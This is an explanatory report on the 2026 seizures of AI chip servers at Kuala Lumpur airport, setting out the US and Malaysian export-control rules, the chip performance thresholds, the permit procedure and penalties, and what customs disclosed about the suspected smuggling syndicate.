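# The October 2026 seizure of AI chip servers at Kuala Lumpur airport

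## AI servers, export controls and Malaysia's place in the trade

On 15 October 2026 Malaysian customs officers seized 30 servers containing advanced AI chips in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur International Airport. The shipment was worth about US$12.2 million, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Customs believes a syndicate was using Malaysia as a transit point on the way to another Asian country.

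The United States restricts the sale of such chips to China, and since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export them or ship them through the country. But most AI servers that arrive in Malaysia are there lawfully. Readers therefore need some knowledge of the goods, the rules and the ordinary trade to judge what one intercepted shipment shows about Malaysia's role.

### The goods and how they change hands

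An AI server is a computer built to hold several AI chips, often eight, for use in a data centre. The chips do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. The server also contains ordinary processors, memory, networking cards, fans and power supplies, but the AI chips account for most of its price. The 30 servers in the October shipment were valued at an average of about US$407,000 each.

AI servers are worth a lot for their size. Nvidia's DGX H100, an eight-chip server that went on sale in 2022, weighs about 130 kilograms and measures roughly 36 by 48 by 90 centimetres. At US$407,000, a machine of that weight would be worth some US$3,100 a kilogram, while air freight within Asia usually costs a few dollars a kilogram. The seized servers may be a different model, so the comparison is only for scale. Thirty DGX H100s would weigh about four tonnes, a small part of one freighter's load.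 Some newer systems are much harder to move without being noticed. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 chips in a liquid-cooled cabinet that weighs more than a tonne and needs plumbing where it is installed.

Nvidia, the dominant seller of AI chips, designs its chips and has other companies manufacture them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H200, for example. A server builder such as Dell or Supermicro buys the chips, often as a finished board of eight, and mounts them in a chassis. The largest cloud companies buy directly from the builder. Smaller buyers tend to go through a distributor or reseller, which may sell the server to another reseller before it reaches the company that will run it. Even that company may not be the user, since many data-centre operators rent out time on their servers.

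Each sale puts another firm between the chip designer and the user. Nvidia knows the server builder and the builder knows the distributor, but both may know the final user only as a name on a form, and export controls depend heavily on that name being correct.

### The trade terms, with one shipment

Suppose a manufacturer in Taiwan sells a server to a company in Thailand, and it travels through Kuala Lumpur. Sending the server out of Taiwan is an export. In Malaysia, the server is in transit if it stays on the same aircraft, and transshipped if handlers unload it and put it on another carrier's flight.

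Between flights, firms can store the server in the airport's free commercial zone, which press reports call the free trade zone. They can send goods on from there without bringing them into the domestic market. Malaysian law also lets them split up, repack and relabel cargo in the zone, all of which is routine in freight.

If a Malaysian distributor instead buys the server, takes delivery and later sells it to the Thai company, sending it on to Thailand is a re-export. If the papers list the Thai company throughout but the server goes to a different buyer in Shenzhen, that is diversion, which means sending controlled goods to a buyer or country other than the one declared or authorised. Everything else in the example is ordinary commerce if the firms hold any permits the goods need.

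Under US rules, a "reexport" is a shipment of a controlled item between two foreign countries, so the journey from Taiwan to Thailand counts as one even though Taiwan's customs service would record it as an export. The rules also cover an "in-country transfer", in which the server changes hands without crossing a border.

### What the United States restricts

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers the American rules. It released its first controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022 and revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

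The revision was needed because Nvidia had designed chips that fell outside the original rule. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the sequence. The 2022 rule covered chips with both high arithmetic performance and fast connections to other chips, which stopped sales of Nvidia's A100 to China. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers. These had roughly the same arithmetic performance but slower connections, and BIS restricted them too in October 2023. Nvidia's next design for China, the H20, had about 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic performance and stayed on sale there until April 2025.

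Since 2023 the US controls have measured chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The H200 can carry out about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The strictest category begins at a TPP of 4,800. It also covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance density, meaning TPP divided by the chip's applicable area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. The density test is meant to stop buyers from assembling the same power out of many smaller chips. Servers containing controlled chips are covered too, because the US list has one entry for the chips (3A090) and another for computers that contain them (4A090).

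The most important destinations here are Macau and China, which for these purposes includes Hong Kong. China is in BIS's Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The controls also depend on who owns the buyer. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance of 31 May 2026 confirming that the licence requirement applies to foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, as it has since November 2023. Selling a controlled server to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore requires a US licence, even if the server never leaves Malaysia.

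The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology, software or equipment. It can therefore cover a chip that a Taiwanese factory made and a Malaysian company owns. For advanced chips, the rule applies to destinations worldwide, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Once a chip comes under the rules, it remains subject to them. A later re-export or in-country transfer is a new transaction that may need its own licence, and whoever makes it is responsible for complying, even if they had no part in the original sale.

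To enforce its export controls, the United States can prosecute people within its reach, impose penalties and cut firms off from future supplies. But it relies on Malaysian customs to stop a shipment in Kuala Lumpur, and customs officers can do so only if Malaysian law gives them grounds.

### Sales to China in late 2026

The position in early December 2026 depends on the chip, the route and the buyer:

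| Transaction | US treatment |
|---|---|
| H200-class or weaker advanced chip, from the United States to a user in China or Macau | Licence; case-by-case review if the exporter meets set conditions |
| The same chip, from a third country to China or Macau | Licence; presumption of denial |
| Stronger chip, such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, to China or Macau by any route | Licence; presumption of denial |
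| Advanced chip to a Chinese-headquartered company outside China | Licence; presumption of denial |
| Advanced chip to Malaysia, for a company with a US headquarters or US ultimate parent | No licence under the new country rule, subject to reporting |
| Advanced chip to Malaysia, for most other buyers | Licence, since 19 November 2026 |

Until 15 January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse applications for all these chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review from that date for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, such as the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The exporter must certify that US customers will not face delays as a result, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States. The recipient must screen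 its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export.

The relaxation covers only exports from the United States. Because factories abroad make these chips, a seller must first import them into the country, where a 25 percent tariff appears to apply, according to Pillsbury's *Trump Administration Takes Several Trade Actions Targeting Advanced AI Semiconductors* (2026). The lawful route for an H200 therefore runs from Taiwan to the United States, through customs and a laboratory, and then to China. A server sent to China from another Asian country through Kuala Lumpur does not follow that route, even if it contains the kind of chip that Washington licenses.

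Chips approved by Washington also need import licences from the Chinese authorities. The first H200s under that system reached ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold US$2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the shipments had stopped, but did not give a reason. The company left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast, according to Betz (2026),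 in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*.

A Chinese buyer who cannot get AI chips may be blocked by either Washington or Beijing. The Reuters figures suggest that the American ban does not directly account for every smuggled server. But buyers still had a motive to smuggle, because Washington had approved only ten Chinese companies to buy the H200 and had made no similar allowance for the more powerful Blackwell chips.

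Two days after Kress's announcement, a new US rule took effect. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, on the ground that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Buyers with an American parent are exempt if the seller files reports. When customs officers opened the shipment in October, a sale to an independent Malaysian company did not ordinarily need a US licence unless the seller knew the goods were going on to China or to another prohibited user or use. The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences worldwide, but BIS never enforced it, and the November rule formally repealed it.

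Congress may tighten export controls further. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill. Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval the plan needed on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws partly on Bloomberg. One of the measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. None of this was law as of 4 December, and a ban would change less than it seems to, because BIS already presumes that it will deny export licences for those chips.

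### Why so many servers reach Malaysia lawfully

Malaysia has attracted nearly US$100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, put the number of approved data-centre projects at 117, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Neither figure is a count of servers, because investment totals also include land, buildings and power equipment, and an approved project may be years from opening.

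The 30 servers at the airport would use a roughly estimated less than half a percent of the power of one 100-megawatt data centre. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts. With 30 percent added for cooling and other overheads, a data centre of that size could hold more than 7,000 of them.

Much of the data centre construction is in Johor, the southern state that faces Singapore across a narrow strait. Johor has cheaper land and more room for power lines than Singapore, whose government paused approvals for new data centres in 2019 and resumed them only gradually from 2022. Operators could serve Singapore's customers and use its undersea cables from a few kilometres away.

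Chinese companies are among the users, and for years the law allowed this. BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that renting out computing power over a network fell outside its export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014 (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A Chinese firm that could not import a restricted chip could still rent time on one in Johor. ChinaTalk treats a Johor cluster linked to ByteDance and the American company Oracle as the largest unknown in its estimate of the computing power that China uses abroad. Servers bound for such sites can serve Chinese customers without being smuggled, so chips in Malaysia for Chinese use have not necessarily been diverted.

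The November rule narrows that opening. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, in any country, when the supplier knows that the site will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with computing power above a combined TPP of 12 million. That equals about 760 H200s, or 95 eight-chip servers. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, are exempt. Data centres that already provide more than the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster consider some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements open to challenge, so it is less clear which past uses were lawful than the 2009 opinion suggests. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) mentions analysts' warnings that closer scrutiny of chips could slow the industry's growth.

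Data centres account for only part of the traffic. Intel opened a plant in Penang in 1972, and chip assembly, packaging and testing has since grown into one of Malaysia's main export industries. The Taiwanese firm Wiwynn builds servers in Johor. Responding to the new US rule, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim stressed the role of American companies that invest in the country's semiconductor industry, The Straits Times reported in *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Such factories send and receive components all day, much of it by air because the parts are light, expensive and urgent. Freight companies have built their schedules and warehouses around these factories.

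A pallet of electronics passing through Kuala Lumpur airport therefore attracts little notice. Customs officers cannot open everything, so they choose what to inspect largely from the paperwork, which gives the description of the goods, their declared value, the sender and the consignee. The servers they found in October had come in declared as electric components, a description that would also fit much of the legitimate cargo around them.

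## What customs reported about the October seizure and the suspected syndicate

### The October inspection

Officers found the 30 servers at about 11:30 a.m. in a warehouse in the airport's free commercial zone. *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers*, from the hardware newsletter Popular AI (2026), attributes the time and place to Bernama, Malaysia's state news agency. The servers had arrived from another Asian country under a single air waybill, which is the airline's receipt and contract for one consignment. A waybill names a shipper and a consignee, but these are often freight forwarders, and the actual seller and buyer may appear only on a second waybill that the forwarder issues. Customs therefore probably had at least two company names on the first day, though not necessarily those of the firms that owned the servers.

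The declaration listed the cargo as "electronic components", or "electric components" in the Associated Press report that Fortune carried. Neither phrase shows that the parts form a complete machine containing chips for which Malaysia may require a permit.

Aspalila Ag Tuah, the airport's customs director, announced the seizure thirteen days later, on 28 October. She told reporters that the servers were bound for another Asian country, according to AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026), which carries Reuters reporting. The shipment lacked the permit required for re-export. Her statement that the servers would be re-exported rested on "initial investigations", so it is less certain than the contents of the warehouse.

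Her department also said the syndicate was sending the servers through Malaysia so that they would face no restrictions on the way to the next destination. It did not specify whose restrictions. It may have meant the American rules, which in October were much stricter for a sale to China than for one to an independent Malaysian company. The syndicate could then have shipped the servers out of Kuala Lumpur as a box of components.

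Malaysia already had its own permit requirement, which covered goods in transit, so the route avoided restrictions only if nobody in Malaysia recognised the cargo. Customs' account therefore depends heavily on the false declaration. Officers could check that part most easily, by comparing the description with the goods. It is harder to establish whether whoever filed the declaration meant to deceive anyone, because forwarders often copy a description from their client.

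To assist the investigation, customs called in a Malaysian firm that had facilitated the shipment. Aspalila did not name the firm, and "facilitated" could mean that it booked the freight, filed the declaration, rented the warehouse space or bought the servers. Being asked to assist does not make the firm a suspect. Popular AI, citing the newspaper Malay Mail, reported that the authorities had made no arrests by the time of the briefing. No court had ruled on the allegations when the newsletter published its account on 31 October.

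The web address of the Malay Mail report refers to AI chips "with potential military uses". Almost any advanced AI chip has such uses, so the phrase is not evidence of a military buyer. Washington restricts the chips partly because of these uses.

### The June seizure

Customs had announced a very similar case four months earlier. At about 4:30 pm on 5 June, officers seized 72 servers in the same free commercial zone. Zulkifli Muhammad, then the airport's customs director, described the case at a press conference on 26 June, according to The Star's *Bid to smuggle AI chips worth RM52mil foiled in KLIA* (2026). These servers had also come from one Asian country and were bound for another, and neither country was named. They were declared as "computer components".

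A customs official said the syndicate had listed Malaysia as a transit destination to get around restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026).

The June investigation had gone further by the time customs announced it. Officers had detained one person, according to The Star's *Customs Dept seizes 72 servers with AI chips worth RM53mil* (2026), and called in a Malaysian company, according to The Standard's *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth 13 mln at Kuala Lumpur airport*. The case came under section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act. Individuals face up to ten years in prison for breaking it knowingly and up to five for doing so unknowingly, according to Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips*, a law firm's note. The penalty for a forwarder or warehouse operator could therefore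 depend heavily on what they knew about the cargo. The October reports from AsiaOne and Fortune do not mention what happened to the person detained in June.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure | 5 June, about 4:30 p.m. | 15 October, about 11:30 a.m. |
| Announcement | 26 June | 28 October |
| Servers | 72 | 30 |
| Declared as | Computer components | Electronic components |
| Customs' valuation | RM52.92 million, including duties and taxes | About RM49.5 million |
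| Average per server | RM0.74 million | RM1.65 million |
| People and firms | One person detained, one Malaysian company called in | One Malaysian firm called in, no arrests by the briefing |

### One syndicate and at least five cases

At the October briefing Aspalila connected the two seizures. She said that customs suspected the same network in both, and that it had linked the syndicate to other cases as well. The reports of what she said differ slightly:

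- AsiaOne has "at least five cases", with seizures worth more than RM100 million in total.
- Fortune has five attempted smuggling operations, including the one in June, and gives no total.
- Popular AI has the October seizure as the fifth case of 2026, with more than RM100 million in goods seized across all five.

Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* gives the total as US$25 million. This is the same total as RM100 million, which was worth about US$24.4 million at the time, and the article draws on the same Reuters report.

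The total is odd when set beside the two seizures that customs has described. Together they come to RM102.42 million, which is already more than RM100 million before the other three cases add anything. How much is left for those cases depends on what the total includes:

| If the total is just over RM100 million and ... | The remaining cases come to at least |
|---|---|
| October is one of the five, and the total uses both published values | Nothing |
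| October is one of the five, and the total leaves out an assumed 5 percent tax on the June goods | RM0.1 million, over three cases |
| October comes on top of the five, and the total leaves it out | RM47 million, over four cases |

The inclusive reading has better support, because Popular AI counts October as the fifth case and Malay Mail calls it the "fifth case" in the URL of its report. Fortune's wording allows the last reading, which would mean that there were other large seizures about which customs has given no details.

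If October is one of the five cases, the other three were probably small. An official who knew that the total was, say, RM150 million would have had every reason to give that figure instead of "more than RM100 million". If the true total was RM110 million, the other three cases would share about RM7.6 million, enough for ten servers at the June value or four or five at the October value. They might also have involved loose chips, or goods that customs had not yet valued.

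Nearly all of the known value was in two of the five shipments, so the count is a better guide to how often customs thinks this network has tried to smuggle goods than to how much it has moved. Reports of the briefing give no date, place or description for the other three, and it is unclear whether they came before or after the June seizure.

Aspalila also did not explain how investigators had linked the cases. The two shipments described involved the same airport zone, a vague cargo description and a journey between two Asian countries, but unrelated smugglers would have good reasons to do the same. Someone moving servers through the airport without a permit would be unlikely to declare them as AI servers, and the free commercial zone is the normal place to hold cargo between flights.

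A shared forwarder, consignee or source of payment would be much stronger evidence of a link, and customs may have such evidence. Both investigations involve a Malaysian company, which would readily explain the link if it were the same one, but it is unclear from the reports whether it was. Customs had already used the word "syndicate" in June, before it made the five-case claim public, so its use of the word does not show that investigators had since uncovered a larger organisation.

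### What the values suggest about the servers

The two shipments had nearly the same value, although the October one contained fewer than half as many servers. In dollars, the averages are about US$403,000 per server in October and US$180,000 in June. (Fortune's dollar total starts from a rounded RM50 million, which gives US$407,000 for October.)

The June figure of RM52.92 million includes duties and taxes. Customs may have reached it by valuing the 72 servers at RM700,000 each, for a total of RM50.4 million, and adding 5 percent, one of Malaysia's two main sales tax rates. None of the reports gives this breakdown, but the result matches exactly, so coincidence seems unlikely. This calculation would also explain why The Star describes the servers as worth more than RM50 million in one sentence and RM52.92 million with taxes in another.

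Those taxes are not normally due on goods that stay in a free commercial zone. If the breakdown is right, the published value includes about RM2.5 million that would have been due only if the servers had entered the domestic market. That amount should not be read as revenue the syndicate evaded.

It is less clear whether the October figure includes tax. It could be 30 servers at RM1.65 million each, or 30 at RM1.5 million each plus tax at 10 percent, the other main rate. Before tax, an October server would be worth about 2.4 times as much as a June one in the first case and 2.1 times in the second, a gap too large for taxes to explain.

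A round price for every machine would also suggest that customs estimated the value instead of adding up invoices. The source of such an estimate matters because a dealer's quotation, the price on the importer's papers and the price a Chinese buyer would pay on the black market could all be quite different. Papers that misdescribe the cargo may well understate its value, too.

With those cautions, the October value is within the range of sellers' asking prices for eight-chip servers from Nvidia's recent Hopper (which includes the H100 and H200) and Blackwell generations. The June value would suit an older or smaller machine. Nvidia listed its eight-chip DGX A100 at US$199,000 when it launched in 2020. The June servers could also have been newer models with four chips, or machines built around cheaper accelerator cards.

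An older chip could still be restricted. The A100, for example, has a TPP of 4,992, just above the 4,800 at which the strictest US category begins. So the lower price in June is no reason to doubt customs' description of the chips as advanced.

These prices are not enough to identify a particular chip, because a server's price also depends on its memory, storage and networking cards. Two servers with the same AI chips can differ in price by tens of thousands of dollars. Prices may also have changed between June and October. The figures are averages, so the October consignment could have held a few very expensive servers and a larger number of cheap ones.

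The number of chips is just as uncertain. The two seizures would contain 816 chips if every server held eight, but only 528 if the June machines held four each and the others eight. The lower total would also be a smaller share of estimated total smuggling.

Customs could clear this up because it has the servers. Manufacturers normally put a model number on the chassis, and software can identify the chips once the machine is on. In June, officers displayed a pallet of the servers to photographers, as a picture in The Straits Times shows.

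### What customs has not disclosed

Customs has withheld most of the details that would show what kind of trade it interrupted. In June it did not identify the chip maker, the syndicate's members or the destination, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). In October Aspalila declined to give the chips' origin or final destination because the case was still under investigation. Popular AI adds that officials had not identified the manufacturer or the final recipient, and that outsiders cannot check which technical threshold the servers met because officials had not named the processors.

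There are ordinary reasons to withhold such details. Naming a buyer could warn others in the network, and naming a country could cause a diplomatic dispute before investigators are sure of their facts. But the public has to take customs' word that these were "advanced AI chips" and that the cases are linked.

It is also unclear why officers opened these particular shipments. Business Today's *Malaysian Customs Foil Attempts To Smuggle Advance Chip Worth US$13 Million* (2026) says a team "raided" the zone in June, which sounds like a response to a tip, while The Standard describes the same event as an inspection. If officers found the servers in routine checks, a good deal of similar cargo has probably passed through unnoticed, but if an informant or a foreign government told them where to look, the two finds are very weak evidence of how much they missed.

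The news reports all rely on what customs officials told reporters at the two briefings. AsiaOne and The Standard carry Reuters copy, Tom's Hardware draws on Reuters, and Fortune carries the Associated Press. Where the reports agree, they are good evidence of what the officials said, but they do not independently confirm that the servers were going where customs believes or that one network was behind them.

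No official named China as the destination in either case. Reuters and the Associated Press mention China because Malaysia introduced its permit rule under American pressure to stop chips from reaching China. China is also the most obvious guess, because a buyer in a country with easier access to the chips would have less reason to disguise an order with a false description.

But "another Asian country" could equally be Vietnam, Thailand or India. The customs statement refers only to the "next destination", which may not have been the last. A network that had already sent the servers through one country to disguise their route could have planned to send them through a second. Even if customs named the country on the onward papers, the buyer might be somewhere else.

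## Malaysia's permit rule for advanced AI chips

Directive No. 1/2025 requires the permit that customs says the October shipment lacked. The Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) issued it with immediate effect on 14 July 2025, fifteen months before officers opened the cargo. Its legal basis is the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a law against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Most buyers of AI servers have nothing to do with such weapons, which could matter a great deal in court.

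### Listed and unlisted goods

The Act controls goods in two ways. Under section 7, the trade minister can put an item on the strategic items list by an order in the Gazette, the government's official record of legal notices. Section 9 then forbids anyone to export, tranship or bring the item in transit without a permit, whatever the buyer wants it for. Section 12 is a catch-all control, which covers unlisted items when they may serve a prohibited use.

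Section 12 of Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010), the version that went to Parliament, requires a person to notify the authorities at least 30 days before exporting certain unlisted items. The duty applies if the authorities have told the person that the item "will or may" be used for a restricted activity, if the person knows this, or if they have reason to believe it. Officials then decide whether the export can go ahead and may require a permit. A restricted activity is one that supports weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, at any stage from development to storage. It also includes taking part in transactions with people engaged in such work. Parliament amended the Act in 2017, but MITI's *FAQ* still lists the same three triggers for notification.

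MITI used a directive to put advanced AI chips under section 12. Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia tightens rules on export of US AI chips* (2025) reports that the ministry presented the directive as a way to close regulatory gaps while it reviewed whether to put the chips on the list. A directive is quick to make because the Strategic Trade Controller, the official in charge of the permit system, can issue it without a Gazette order. MITI's *Announcements* (2025) include similar directives on ball bearings, from December 2024, and on goods usable in nuclear programmes or missiles, from August 2025.

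The review does not seem to have led to a listing. In April 2026, MITI's web page *Strategic Trade Act 2010 and Subsidiary Legislations* still gave the date of the list's latest amendment as 2 June 2025, six weeks before the directive. The WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026), which records Malaysia's 17 July 2026 notification of the control, describes the chips as unlisted goods. The June seizure was also a section 12 case. A Gazette order between mid-July and October would have changed the legal position, but the reports of the October briefing do not mention one.

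In January 2025, MITI also proposed letting itself change the list by a simple announcement, according to *Malaysia*, a note by the law firm Baker McKenzie. MITI hoped to have this and some 30 other amendments in force on 1 January 2026.

### Which chips and servers the directive covers

The main entry in MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) has the code 3U090. Baker McKenzie points out that it mirrors the American entry 3A090, so an exporter who knows a chip's US classification has most of the information needed to tell whether 3U090 covers it.

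The formula for total processing performance is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can carry out each second. The formula doubles this number because manufacturers count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The operations per second on a data sheet already include this doubling. If the chip supports several bit lengths, the rule uses the highest result.

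The Nvidia H100's data sheet lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. The directive excludes sparsity, which lowers the figure to 1,979 trillion. Multiplying this by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. Dividing the TPP by the chip's area of 814 square millimetres gives a performance density of about 19.4.

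The H20 manages 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 2,368. It uses the same large piece of silicon with much of it switched off, so its density is only about 2.9. The directive covers a chip that meets any one of four tests:

| Test in 3U090 | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| a.1: TPP of 4,800 or more | Meets it | TPP too low |
| a.2: TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more | Meets it | Density too low |
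| b.1: TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 and density from 1.6 to below 5.92 | Above the range | TPP too low by 32 |
| b.2: TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Above the range | Density too low |

The H100 reaches more than three times the main threshold. The H20 misses the lower tier by just over 1 percent. Its switched-off silicon helps keep it out of that tier, because the density formula counts the chip's whole area, not only the working part. With the same performance and an area below 740 square millimetres, the H20 would have met test b.2.

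Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below the American thresholds, which Malaysia later copied. The US government stopped the chip's sale in April 2025 through a letter to Nvidia about its memory and connection speeds, without changing the thresholds. Based on these thresholds, H20s could pass through Kuala Lumpur without a permit under 3U090 even while Nvidia needed an American licence to sell them to China.

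Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres are exempt, but only if their TPP is below 4,800. The rule therefore covers Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card with a TPP of about 5,285.

A second entry, 4U090, extends the control to computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain such a chip. The test applies to each chip separately, so a server with one H100 is covered but a server with eight H20s is not, even though their combined TPP is nearly 19,000. Other codes cover machines that an exporter might otherwise classify by another feature, such as encryption.

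The current version is from 8 December 2025, though it keeps the July date and signature. The revision seems to have changed little of substance. Rahmat Lim described the same product codes and duty to notify in August 2025, and Baker McKenzie had already described the same supporting documents. In the annex to the ministry's guideline for industry, 4U090 has only a paragraph (a), although a note beside it refers to a paragraph (b). The December text has both, which may be a drafting correction and doesn't change which servers need a permit.

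MITI's announcement was about chips of US origin, and AsiaOne and Fortune still described the rule that way in October 2026. Rahmat Lim and Baker McKenzie note that the directive itself is not limited to US chips. It would also cover a Huawei chip above the thresholds. Prosecutors therefore do not have to establish whether a chip that Nvidia designed in California and TSMC made in Taiwan is of US origin.

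### A shipment through the procedure

Suppose a Malaysian freight forwarder plans to move 30 H100 servers from Taiwan to a data centre in Thailand through Kuala Lumpur, where they are due to land on 1 March. MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* sets out what the forwarder must do.

1. **Identify the product.** The forwarder compares the manufacturer's specifications and export classification number with the directive's annex. If it cannot tell whether the servers are covered, it must go on to the next step anyway.
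2. **File the assessment form.** The forwarder emails the AI Chip Assessment form to the Strategic Trade Secretariat, MITI's permit office, by 30 January, at least 30 days ahead. The form asks for the chip model and quantity, the end user, the intended use, the route and the final destination. It also asks whether the end user is a military body and whether anyone has sanctioned it.
3. **Attach the documents.** These include the export classification number, the technical data and the US re-export licence "if applicable".
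4. **Wait for a decision.** The Secretariat replies by email to say whether the shipment needs a permit. The guideline sets no deadline for the reply.
5. **Apply for the permit.** If the shipment needs one, the forwarder registers and applies online. The Secretariat aims to decide within five working days of receiving a complete application.

In its FAQ, the ministry tells companies to apply for a permit at least 30 days before shipping, but it is unclear whether that period can overlap with the 30 days' notice. If it cannot, the forwarder would have to start about two months before shipping. A single-use permit is valid for up to six months. Companies with an approved internal compliance programme can get permits that cover repeated shipments for up to two years.

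The American licence may be the most useful document in the file. The forwarder could usually have left it out before November 2026, when the American rule covered in The Star's *US to impose new export licence requirements on advanced chips to Malaysia* (2026) took effect. If the servers were going on to China, the forwarder would be unlikely to have a licence, because BIS applies a presumption of denial. Malaysian officials can therefore learn a good deal from a missing licence without investigating the buyer themselves.

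They may have little other information. Permit applicants normally submit an end-use statement, in which the buyer explains what the goods are for. But amendments in 2017 relaxed this requirement for transit and transshipment when the applicant does not own the goods, according to *Strategic Trade Act (Amendment) 2017 Townhall* (Yusof, 2017). A forwarder can instead submit invoices, packing lists or air waybills, which are the documents a smuggler would find easiest to falsify.

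Once the forwarder has the permit, it must also declare the servers as controlled goods. Malaysia's K2 and K8 customs forms have a field for this.

The guideline confirms that the directive applies in free commercial zones. It applies even to goods that never leave the zone for the Malaysian market, because the Act covers taking goods out of the country or bringing them in on the way to another country. Moving servers between a free zone and the rest of Malaysia does not count as an export, as MITI's *Circular on Movement of Strategic/ Unlisted Items* (2012) explained. The Act does not control imports either, so a Malaysian company can import restricted servers and keep them for years without a strategic trade permit. Officials may learn of the servers only when someone tries to send them abroad.

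The guideline's warning signs for exporters include goods sent to a free zone with no clear onward destination, shell companies as buyers, and large deals with new or unknown firms.

### Penalties

Breaking section 12 carries these maximum penalties for goods other than arms:

| | Individual | Company |
|---|---|---|
| With intent or knowledge | 10 years in prison, a fine of RM10 million, or both | Fine of RM20 million |
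| Without intent or knowledge | 5 years in prison, a fine of RM5 million, or both | Fine of RM10 million |

The same figures were minimums in the 2010 bill. The 2017 amendments turned the Act's minimum penalties into maximums, so a court can now impose much less.

The maximum fine for a company is about 40 percent of the October cargo's declared value, so losing the servers would cost their owner more. The 2010 bill has a section on forfeiting seized goods when no one is prosecuted, so the state might keep the servers without having to defend its reading of the directive in court.

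MITI's *STA2010 Regulatory Updates* (2022) describes regulations that also let officials settle some offences for a payment, apparently including section 12 offences committed without intent. A prosecution needs the Public Prosecutor's written consent, according to MITI's *Strategic Trade Act 2010*.

Forwarders have particular reason to worry. When MITI invited them to a workshop in October 2025, it said the directive introduced a "legal liability" for them to comply with the controls. The US State Department's export control programme helped organise the workshop, which had 40 places.

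### The link to weapons of mass destruction

It is surprisingly hard to establish who must notify the Secretariat. The official texts give different answers:

| Text | Who must notify | Who needs a permit |
|---|---|---|
| Section 12 in the 2010 bill | Anyone told by the authorities, or who knows or has reason to believe, that the item will or may serve a restricted activity | Anyone whose export officials allow on that condition |
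| Directive No. 1/2025 | Anyone who knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect such a use | Anyone moving "such" chips, after officials decide whether to allow it |
| Industry guideline | Anyone moving a chip that meets the thresholds, or that might | Anyone the Secretariat tells to apply |
| MITI's press statement | Anyone who knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect misuse or a restricted activity | Everyone moving high-performance chips of US origin |

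The last row follows The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025). The conflict was visible from the first day, when Bloomberg Law's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025) reported both a general permit requirement and the condition about reasonable grounds in consecutive paragraphs.

Suppose a trader without a permit sends H100 servers to a Chinese online retailer that wants to improve its product recommendations. The trader knows that the US government would object. The shipment is illegal under the press statement, but it may be lawful in Malaysia under the directive's wording because nobody involved suspects any connection with weapons of mass destruction.

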